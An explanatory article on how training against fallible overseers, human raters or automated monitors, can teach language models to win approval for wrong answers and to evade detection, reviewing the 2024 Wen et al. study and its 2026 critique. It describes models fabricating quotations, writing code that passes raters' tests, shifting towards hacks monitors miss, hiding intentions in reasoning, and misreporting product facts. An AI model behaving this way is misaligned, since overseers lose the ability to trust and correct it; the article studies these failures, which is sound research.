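# Models that learn to mislead human raters as a precedent for models that evade automated monitors

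## How does an overseer's verdict become a model's training target?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through two broad phases of training. In the first, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In the second, an overseer scores what the model writes, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The overseer may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or an automated monitor that looks for misbehaviour, and all three make mistakes.

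Two bodies of research study what a model learns from an overseer's mistakes. The older one is about human raters. In its central experiment, from 2024, researchers reported that ordinary training on human judgements made models better at winning approval for wrong answers. The newer one, which began in 2025, is about automated monitors. Researchers penalised models whenever a monitor flagged them, and found that misbehaviour could continue while detection fell. In both cases, a judgement about an output is turned into a number, and training adjusts the model to raise that number.

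### From human judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a model on people's judgments of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe for OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT as the standard one. The recipe starts with a model that can already answer questions, which InstructGPT learned to do from roughly 10,000 worked examples.

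Developers then collect judgements from raters. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale that the developers later collapse into a winner and a loser. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so comparisons take less effort to collect than written answers. When both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one, and the dataset records it as the better answer. The data also reflects raters' tastes. Lambert lists several that researchers have found, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the user.

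Training needs far more scores than people can give, so the next step is to fit a reward model, a model that predicts human judgements. Developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that puts out a single number, r, for any answer. They assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

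A gap of zero between two answers' scores gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting means minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, which pushes winners' scores up and losers' scores down until the gaps match the raters' choices as well as they can. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no point on the scale means "true". A score only predicts how an answer would fare against other answers with these raters.

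Last comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drag the model a long way from where it started, so developers subtract a penalty for drift:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

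Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers that the policy writes. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is β × log 20, or about 3β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how far it can change to raise its score.

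The penalty exists because of what Lambert calls over-optimisation, where the reward keeps climbing but the quality of the answers eventually peaks and then declines. He cites a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained against one of the two. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test is good at detecting quirks of a single reward model but poor at detecting errors that raters make consistently, because both halves of the data contain those errors. The drift penalty has a similar limitation, since it depends on how far the policy has moved and not on whether it moved towards the truth.

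### Three rewards for one wrong answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they talk about "reward". The oracle reward is the score the developer wants to raise, such as whether the answer is correct. The human rating is the score a person gives the answer in limited time. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model, and is the only one of the three that the algorithm raises directly.

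In one example from Wen and colleagues, the model must say whether redirecting funds, in relation to open-access journals, (A) could improve the publications overall or (B) would bring publishers more money. After RLHF, the model chose B, which was wrong, and supported it with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including gains to the British and American economies of billions of dollars a year. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

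That answer has an oracle reward of 0 and a human rating of 1. The paper does not give the answer's training reward, but if raters find statistics persuasive, a reward model fitted to their judgements will tend to score statistics highly, whether or not the statistics are real.

The oracle's answers for this dataset came from three to five people who could take as long as they liked over a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The raters in the experiment had three minutes. The oracle's advantage therefore comes mostly from having more time and more people, not from superhuman ability. Developers accept the gap because careful group judgement is too expensive to use at the scale of training.

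A flaw that exists only in the reward model does limited harm, because the text it produces scores well but looks bad, and people reject it. Flaws that the reward model shares with the raters are dangerous because developers would naturally check the model by showing some outputs to people, who would miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues call the resulting behaviour U-Sophistry when it arises from ordinary RLHF without developers intending it. They measure it mainly by the rater false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct.

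### What a monitor reads and what it misses

A monitor is an automated system that reads a record of a model's work and flags misbehaviour. The record can be the model's final output, its actions, its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), or its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report how well monitors do with actions alone, with the chain of thought alone, and with everything, since the differences show how much access to the reasoning helps. It can help a lot because models that exploit a flaw in their reward often state the plan outright in their reasoning, even when their actions look unremarkable, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out. This advantage lasts only while models keep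 reasoning in readable text that matches what they are doing, and OpenAI has reported a substantial drop in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built two typical monitors to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is given instead of doing the intended task. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a score between 0 and 1. The other was a judge, a larger language model that read each output alongside a general description of reward hacking and scored it from 0 to 10. The model in training wrote no chain of thought for either monitor to read.

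A monitor's score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a threshold. Monitor recall is the share of actual misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest work that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers commonly fix the false alarm rate at a tolerable level and then measure recall. Wong and colleagues fixed it at 5%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a stricter limit. The researchers ran each monitor over transcripts of models passing coding tasks honestly, set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 2% of them, and then counted how many known hacks it flagged at that threshold. One of the two benchmarks had 187 honest transcripts, and 2% of 187 is fewer than four, so that threshold depends on very few cases.

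A monitor needs a low false alarm rate because honest work usually outnumbers misbehaviour. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hack, a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false alarm rate produces 80 correct flags and 198 wrong ones. False alarm rates can be much higher. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested monitors for faulty reasoning, rather than misbehaviour, on 193 error-free chains of reasoning. The best monitor flagged about 1% of them. The worst flagged 84%, which makes it unusable because it would interrupt nearly everything.

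Recall can also be very poor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts in which models were hacking. Measuring recall requires a record of what the model did that is independent of the monitor's flags. The oracle reward serves the same purpose for human raters. To get this record, the researchers built tasks with both a flawed reward and a true reward, and counted a model as hacking when it scored high on the flawed one and low on the true one.

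*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a related measure, which multiplies how often a misleading cue changes the model's answer by how often the monitor misses those changes. If the cue changes 40% of answers and the monitor flags three-quarters of those, misbehaviour goes undetected in 10% of all cases. That rate can fall because the model behaves better or because the monitor catches more. A fall in the number of flags is more ambiguous still, since the model may have improved or the monitor may have stopped working.

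### Watching with a monitor and training on its verdict

Developers can use the same monitor to watch a model or to train it. When they only watch, a flag alerts a person or stops an action, and the model's parameters don't change. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the agents involved in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if the monitoring had been running. This is OpenAI's own judgement of what would have happened. Developers can also train the model on the monitor's verdict, which Wong and colleagues tried both as a penalty, which subtracts reward from a flagged output, and as a filter, which drops flagged outputs from training.

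Suppose a hack adds H to a model's reward, a flag from the monitor subtracts a penalty P, and the monitor's recall on hacks of that kind is c. The average reward for hacking is then H − cP. If H is 3 and P is 4, that average is −0.6 at 90% recall and about 2.3 at 18% recall. A model can escape the penalty by giving up hacking or by shifting towards hacks for which c is low. The monitor's term in the reward goes to zero in both cases, so it doesn't favour the one the developer wanted. Davies and Bearman similarly warn that penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought creates pressure to hide an intention while the behaviour stays the same.

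"Positive" means approval for a human rater but a flag for an automated monitor. A rater's false positive therefore corresponds to a monitor's miss, and a monitor's false positive corresponds to a rater rejecting a good answer.

| What the model did | Human rater's error | Monitor's error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or misbehaviour | Approves it (rater false positive) | Fails to flag it (a miss, which lowers recall) |
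| Correct answer or honest work | Rejects it | Flags it (false alarm, or monitor false positive) |

The top row matters most for training. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, 20 are wrong but convincing, and 40 are plainly wrong. A rater approves the first 60, so the rater false positive rate is 20 out of 60 wrong answers, or 33%. If training then halves the number of rejected answers relative to approved ones, the proportions become 50% correct, 25% convincingly wrong and 25% plainly wrong. Correctness has risen by 10 points and approval by 15, but the rater false positive rate has also risen to 50%, even though no individual answer has become more persuasive. The same calculation applies to a monitor if correct answers represent honest work, convincing wrong answers represent unflagged misbehaviour, and plainly wrong answers represent flagged misbehaviour. The monitor's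 recall then drops from 67% to 50%.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It implies that training a model on the verdicts of a fallible overseer, whether a human rater or a monitor, favours whatever that overseer wrongly accepts, which experiments can test.

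## What did the 2024 study of human raters find?

Wen and colleagues tested that prediction on people. They trained two small language models on automated substitutes for human approval, then paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training. The raters approved more of the later outputs, although hardly any more of those outputs were correct. The raters also approved a much larger share of the incorrect ones.

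Software supplied the rewards during training, and these raters gave their verdicts only afterwards, so the verdicts played no part in the training. A trick that worked only on the software would not have changed them, so the effect had to carry over from the training reward to people.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

By 2024 researchers had many examples of models exploiting accidental flaws in a reward. Most of these exploits fooled no one. In one game, a program steering a boat went in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly for points. In 2017 Paulus and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that would do well on an automatic score, and the results scored highly but were barely readable.

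In other experiments on misleading behaviour, the researchers deliberately induced it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to deceive people subtly. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a "sleeper agent" model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) designed flawed rewards to steer a model towards kinds of misbehaviour they already had in mind. Wen and colleagues call this I-Sophistry, for "intended". They object that such experiments don't show whether anything similar happens when nobody is trying to cause it. A result counts as U-Sophistry only if a developer might use the same reward, fine-tuning data and prompts in good faith.

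Both names refer to the developers' intentions. "Unintended" sophistry is sophistry that the developers did not intend, whether or not the model was trying to mislead.

Whether the misleading behavior was unintended is also a matter of degree, since every reward model has flaws and researchers usually know roughly what they are. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports flaws in the training setup and includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who concede that intentionality is a spectrum. They defend the word "unintended" by saying that they never prompted or fine-tuned the models to deceive, and never explicitly rewarded deception.

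### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. Guessing would be right half the time.

The second task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic programming problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a chosen input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

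Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Each first learned its task by imitating worked examples, 531 for Llama 2 and 2,148 for DeepSeek-Coder. The resulting model is the "initial model" in every comparison below. Reinforcement learning then trained Llama 2 on 8,525 questions and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,165 programming problems, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation.

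For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models in separate runs. They trained the task-specific one on verdicts that an earlier study had collected from people judging answers with arguments, without a time limit. They trained the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena votes are widely accepted as feedback for judging commercial models, so the run with the general reward model is closer to ordinary practice.

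No comparable collection of human verdicts existed for programs, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how raters check code. Raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided large or complicated inputs. The researchers designed the training reward to imitate this habit. A program scored 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that most of the initial model's own attempts could pass.

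This is a hand-built substitute for a reward model, so calling the training RLHF stretches the term a little. But its verdicts correlated with those of human raters almost as strongly as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63). The oracle reward's correlation with the raters was 0.49, so two easy tests predicted a rater's verdict on a program better than the program's correctness did.

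### The raters and their working conditions

For the questions, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round of ten arguments each. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The trial removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept 10. They dropped the others for submitting what looked like ChatGPT's work or writing careless tests. The screening makes the results more striking because it removed some of the people who would have been easiest to mislead.

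Raters had ten minutes to evaluate each program, and could write their own tests and run the code. They had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could search it for a quotation but not read it all.

Each rater gave a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that the output was correct. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as disapproval. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned between $9 for being right with full confidence and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. The researchers did not tell raters which model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

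### Approval rose faster than correctness

| Setup | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before → after | Rater false positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% (+15.6 points) | 41.0% → 65.1% (+24.1 points) |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% (+7.4 points) | 46.7% → 70.2% (+23.5 points) |
| Programs, two-simplest-tests reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% (+14.4 points) | 29.6% → 47.9% (+18.3 points) |

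Approval is the share of all outputs that raters judged correct. The error rate includes both approvals of wrong outputs and rejections of correct ones. All changes are in percentage points.

Approval rose in all three setups, but Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely increased. For the run with the general reward, Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy at about 52% before training and about 50% after it. The questions had two options, so both figures are close to what guessing would achieve.

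After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters who read its arguments had an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The largest rise in percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%, made raters 59% more likely to approve a wrong answer. The equivalent figure is 50% for the general reward and 62% for programs. Readers have often misread the size of these effects. The abstract by Wen and colleagues gives the largest rise as "24.1%", and Gizmodo, in *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows*, reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer.

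The researchers calculated the rater false positive rate using only questions that both the initial model and the trained model got wrong. This removes most of the distortion that occurs when training fixes a model's obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones. But a rise in the rate still doesn't show that the model acquired a new skill. The initial model may have given both convincing and clumsy wrong answers, and training may only have made the convincing ones more common. The harm to a developer relying on the raters would be the same in either case.

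The samples are fairly small. For each setup the researchers drew 250 questions. On 200 of them the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and on the other 50 only one model was right. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error rates over the whole dataset. Each false positive rate is therefore based on roughly 100 wrong outputs per model. If each output got one independent verdict, the standard error on the difference between two such rates would be about 7 points, and the observed rises would be 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors. That is enough to reject chance as an explanation, but the exact sizes are uncertain, and a true rise of 12 points, or of 35, would not be very surprising.

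### Were the raters careless, or just unlucky choices?

Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible raters had produced the whole effect. The error rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with programs. A paired t-test, which estimates how often a rise at least this large would occur if training had no effect, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The evidence about programs is weaker because it comes from only ten people and its p-value is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

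The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On questions, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. On programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, which the researchers attributed to raters knowing that the problems were hard. These confidence figures aren't proper probabilities, because the researchers set the pay to discourage "unsure" answers.

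### What changed in the arguments

Both the initial model and the model trained with reinforcement learning made up evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. The initial model's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model was also better at finding real passages that seemed to support its answer when quoted out of context. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose the alien race. The initial model quoted a line about everyone being happy, and the rater objected that it had no bearing on whether the Belphins were robots. The trained model quoted a line about coming from beyond the stars, and the rater accepted the argument.

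Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model contradicted itself less. When asked whether some robots felt protective or neutral towards humans, both the initial and trained models wrongly answered "neutral". The initial model then described the robots as programmed to be kind and helpful, which revealed the error. The trained model supported its answer with a quotation about machines so regular and obedient that they could not be hostile, and the rater found this logical.

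A third kind of argument looked like step-by-step reasoning but included a step that didn't follow. In one example about academic journals, the trained model started with the fact that authors can pay to make an article free to read, then inferred a false distinction between two types of journal. The rater approved the argument with 75% confidence, but noted that it should have defined its terms.

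The researchers picked these cases to illustrate patterns and did not count how often each pattern occurred, and some cases fit their pattern badly. In their other example of improved consistency, the model answers that a survey supports a conclusion about librarians, but most of its argument lists faults in the survey, which would better support the answer it rejected. The rater approved the answer and gave one of those faults as the reason, so this looks more like a case of rater confusion than of improved consistency.

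### What changed in the programs

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote (usually three to five), while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one problem about counting words in a text editor, the trained model's program passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial model's program failed the rater's first test and all of the benchmark's tests.

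That program was at least somewhat better than the one it replaced. In other cases the trained model's work was worse and still won approval. One problem was to determine whether two parallel lines could cover a set of points. The initial model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough that the rater spotted a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program passed 32.6%. Its logic was too tangled to follow, so the rater wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all three.

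The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is a count of the separate routes a program can take as it runs. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict and exploit the tests people will write. A simpler explanation fits equally well. The reward was based on two easy tests, raters also write easy tests, and programs shaped by training to pass the first kind will tend to pass the second, even if the model has no concept of a rater. The loss of readability is harder to explain as a strategy, because the reward did not directly favor confusing code. It depended only on the code's output, so a confusing program scored the same as a clear one that passed the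 same tests.

### Training on the oracle reward instead

If flaws in the training reward cause the problem, a reward without them should remove most of it. The researchers trained further models on the oracle reward, which gave credit only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Raters then judged these models on 160 of the original 250 questions.

This time correctness went up, which also indicates that the training code could improve a model when the reward favored correctness. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the rater false positive rate rose far less than it had with the stand-in rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that imperfections in the training reward lead models to exploit human weaknesses.

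This is a good comparison for programs because both rewards ran tests on the code and differed in whether a program had to pass the two simplest tests or the whole set. Raters became more confident about the oracle-trained model's programs, and their confidence also matched correctness better.

The comparison is weaker for questions because the oracle reward there depended only on which option the model chose, so training did not push its arguments to become more convincing. Raters found the arguments unpersuasive and often answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval and kept the false positive rate down. The low rate may therefore be due as much to the reward ignoring arguments as to its favoring correct answers. Separating these explanations would require a reward for persuasive arguments that applied only when the answer was correct, which the study did not include.

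### The probe test, and what it leaves open

The researchers tried to catch misleading outputs by looking inside the model with a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used successfully on the sleeper agent earlier in 2024. The original method needs only two short texts, one in which a model answers "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". Subtracting the activations for one text from those for the other gives a direction inside the model, and the probe scores any new output by how far its activations lie along that direction.

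This method achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the activations, tried many settings, and reported the best result. It still did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

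They take the failure as a warning that detectors that work on deliberately built deception may not work on deception that ordinary training produces. The warning is fair, and it applies to any safety method that has succeeded only on models that researchers made misbehave on purpose. But a probe also has a different task in each test. The sleeper agent writes flawed code only when its trigger appears, so a probe can succeed by detecting which state the model is in. The RLHF model has no known trigger. It writes programs and arguments in the same way throughout, and some of them are wrong. A probe would have to pick out the wrong ones, which is possible only if the model's activations differ between correct and incorrect outputs.

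When a 7-billion-parameter model gets a hard programming problem wrong, there may be no internal sign of the error for any probe to find. Or the sign may exist in a form that this probe could not detect. The result is consistent with either explanation.

The study measured only the models' outputs and people's reactions to them. It did not establish whether the models represented their answers as false, or test whether they aimed to mislead. "Mislead" in the paper's title describes the effect on the raters. Even the invented quotations don't establish intent, since language models often produce false statements with no sign of a purpose, and the initial model invented quotations too. To find evidence of intent, researchers would need an independent measure of which answer a model's internal state favoured before it began to argue, so that they could count how often it argued for the other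 one.

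## How well does the evidence about human raters hold up?

The raters in the 2024 study judged models whose training had faults that the paper didn't mention. Chandna and colleagues presented these faults in 2026 at ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They had set out to repeat the experiment with AI feedback instead of human feedback, and began by running the original code on the reading-comprehension questions with the general reward model.

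As in the published results, the training reward rose while accuracy fell. But each newly trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B 88.5% of the time, which they hadn't noticed. A model that picks one letter almost regardless of the question can't be relying much on the passage, so Chandna and colleagues checked how much of the passage it received.

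### What the models could not see

The training code cut each story to 482 tokens. Some cutting was unavoidable, because a typical story has about 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096, but the model's limit was more than eight times higher than the one used. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable. GPT-4o may have misclassified some, although it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

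A model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed on the others would score about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing on every question. Training could therefore raise accuracy by at most about six points, unless the model found clues in the wording of the answer options.

Neither the general nor the task-specific reward model received any of the story. Each was given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. It could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded right, so training could mainly improve how the arguments sounded.

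The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off some problem descriptions at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues put the affected share at about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their more detailed check, and they don't explain the difference. The reward was less compromised because it was based on real tests, so the model could still earn it by writing a better program.

Training also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may help explain why the trained model's code was so hard to read. A long program with many small helper functions could be cut off at the limit and fail its tests, so training may have favoured dense code whether or not it confused anyone. Chandna and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They would be somewhat surprised if this truncation accounted for most of the effect on programs.

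### The repaired experiment

For their own version, Chandna and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also rewrote the model's prompt to require reasoning before the answer, whereas the original had asked for the answer first. In the reward model's new prompt, they asked it to judge whether the answer was correct and marked which quotations matched the story word for word.

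The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. An appendix gives 36% to 70% for what appears to be the same run.

Several things had changed at once, so the researchers then ran an ablation, which undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected of a model that can't read the story, but the reward hacking did not come back.

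| Model and prompts | Stories cut short, reward model sees none | Full stories for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy slips from about 52% to 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, revised prompts | Accuracy stays near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, no reward hacking |

The missing text clearly explains why accuracy could not improve. It does not by itself explain the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information, but their ablation contradicts this, because the information was missing there too. Something about Llama 2 or the original prompts must also have mattered. The researchers did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, but argue that the original result is fragile whichever change made the difference. That seems right, because an effect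 that disappears when a developer moves to the next version of a small model, or asks for reasoning before the answer, is a poor guide to RLHF in general.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, since a run counts only if the training reward rises and accuracy falls. In the original experiment accuracy fell by only about two points, so a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a run counts. A run in which the reward rose while accuracy stayed level would not count, even though it would look much like what Wen and colleagues found with human raters, where approval rose and correctness barely changed. The ablation therefore can't establish that the model would not have misled human raters.

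Even the successful run leaves this open, because 28% of its answers were still wrong and nobody measured how convincing they were. Suppose the rater false positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment with this reward model. Wrong answers that raters approved would have fallen from about 24% of all answers (51% × 47%) to about 20% (28% × 70%). A developer would be better off overall, but the remaining mistakes would be harder for raters to catch.

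The length of training matters too, because reward hacking can appear late. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a model answer questions about its own work, such as whether a solution was correct, and used those answers as its training reward. Accuracy improved and then levelled off, but after much more training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Showing the model the true answers to 1% of prompts when it judged its work prevented the collapse. This supports the view that giving an overseer too little information makes exploitation more likely. The late collapse also means that a single run without reward hacking is weak evidence that none would appear with more training.

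Chandna and colleagues had an academic budget, and each run took eight specialised processors about three days. They repaired only one of the three original setups, leaving out the one with the task-specific reward model and the one with programs. They also showed no outputs to human raters, and no later study appears to have repeated that part of the experiment.

### The original researchers' reply

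The original researchers replied that they had built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision. They described their work as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build to exhibit a failure so that they can study it. They said they had not intended for the models to deceive people.

They defended the shortened texts by pointing out that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates its inputs. Leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't. This is a fair defense of truncation in general, but it is less persuasive for a limit of 482 tokens on a model that accepts 4,096. A developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would also normally fix the problem before training.

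They hid the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. Earlier experiments on debate between AI models had also used judges who could not read the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a second debater arguing for the opposite answer. The reward model also had less access to the story than the study's own raters, who could open the passage and search it. And raters' limited time is no reason to hide most of the story from the model that had to answer the question.

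Still, overseers who lack the information they need are common outside the laboratory. A rater often can't check a medical claim, or see what an AI agent did in a computer system before the agent reported success. A study of training under these conditions would be useful if it were presented as one.

The reply treats intention as a spectrum, and the missing passages are hard to place on it. If the researchers chose to hide the passages, they deliberately created a reward that could not favour the truth, which puts the experiment nearer the "intended" end. If the passages were missing by mistake, the result was unintended in the ordinary sense, but it came from a fault that competent developers would try to avoid. Neither reading fits the paper's abstract, which describes "a standard RLHF pipeline".

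### Which claims survive

The human ratings still hold up, because faults in the training code do not change what the raters decided. After training, they approved a larger share of wrong answers in all three setups. If anything, the faults make one part of the result more interesting. Arguments shaped to satisfy a reward model that could not check quotations also worked on raters who could, so misleading habits learned against a weaker overseer can carry over to a stronger one.

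The results on the reading-comprehension questions do not support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. In that experiment, neither the model nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer. Developers of commercial systems try to avoid that situation, so the effect sizes should not be applied to those systems. Chandna and colleagues think the underlying risk is plausible and accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute whether this experiment measured how strongly standard training leads models to act on that incentive.

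For programs, the claim that models learn to mislead human raters is weakened but still holds. It rests on only ten raters. The reward also came from two easy tests, so the result provides little evidence about reward models fitted to human judgements.

The criticism also narrows what "mislead" can mean here. During training on the questions, the model usually could not know the correct answer, so it had little opportunity to learn to conceal it. It learned to guess and argue well for the guess, which is closer to bluffing than to lying.

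### When the model has the right answer

Two related studies gave the model the facts it needed. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an AI shopping assistant could see a table of features for three products, but the customer could not and had to ask. The researchers trained the assistant on the preferences of simulated customers, played by a larger language model, who rated the conversation before finding out whether the product suited them. As training went on, the customers' satisfaction rose but their true outcomes got worse, until the average outcome was worse than buying nothing.

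The researchers then let the simulated customers learn the outcome of the purchase before giving their ratings, and outcomes improved along with satisfaction. In a separate study with real people, participants who used an assistant trained this way were also better served and more satisfied. Of the newer human studies, this one is the closest to the experiment on judging correct and incorrect answers, but it tests a proposed remedy and does not repeat that experiment.

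In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such assistants claimed about the cheapest product. They varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, an assistant based on Llama 3 claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

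The model's estimate of the facts deteriorated less than its statements did. The researchers measured that estimate by asking the model the same question in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave each answer. This measure is indirect, but the false claims contradict information in the prompt, so missing context can't explain them. Missing context could, however, explain much of the result of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

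The weakness of these two studies is that the customers whose feedback shaped the training were language models, which may be easier to please than people. Another language model classified the claims. The studies show that a model can learn to misreport facts available to it when the feedback comes before the consequences, but how often human feedback has that effect remains uncertain.

### Feedback from users

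Chandna and colleagues do accept one kind of evidence from real products, which concerns feedback from users rather than paid annotators. An annotator judges answers for a developer, usually under instructions, and has no personal stake in most of them. A user rates an answer to their own question, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may reward reassurance, flattery or a promise that later proves false.

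The conversation can also contain information about the user, but the model generally has none about which annotator will judge an answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. This limit does not apply when annotators chat with the model themselves before rating it, as some do.

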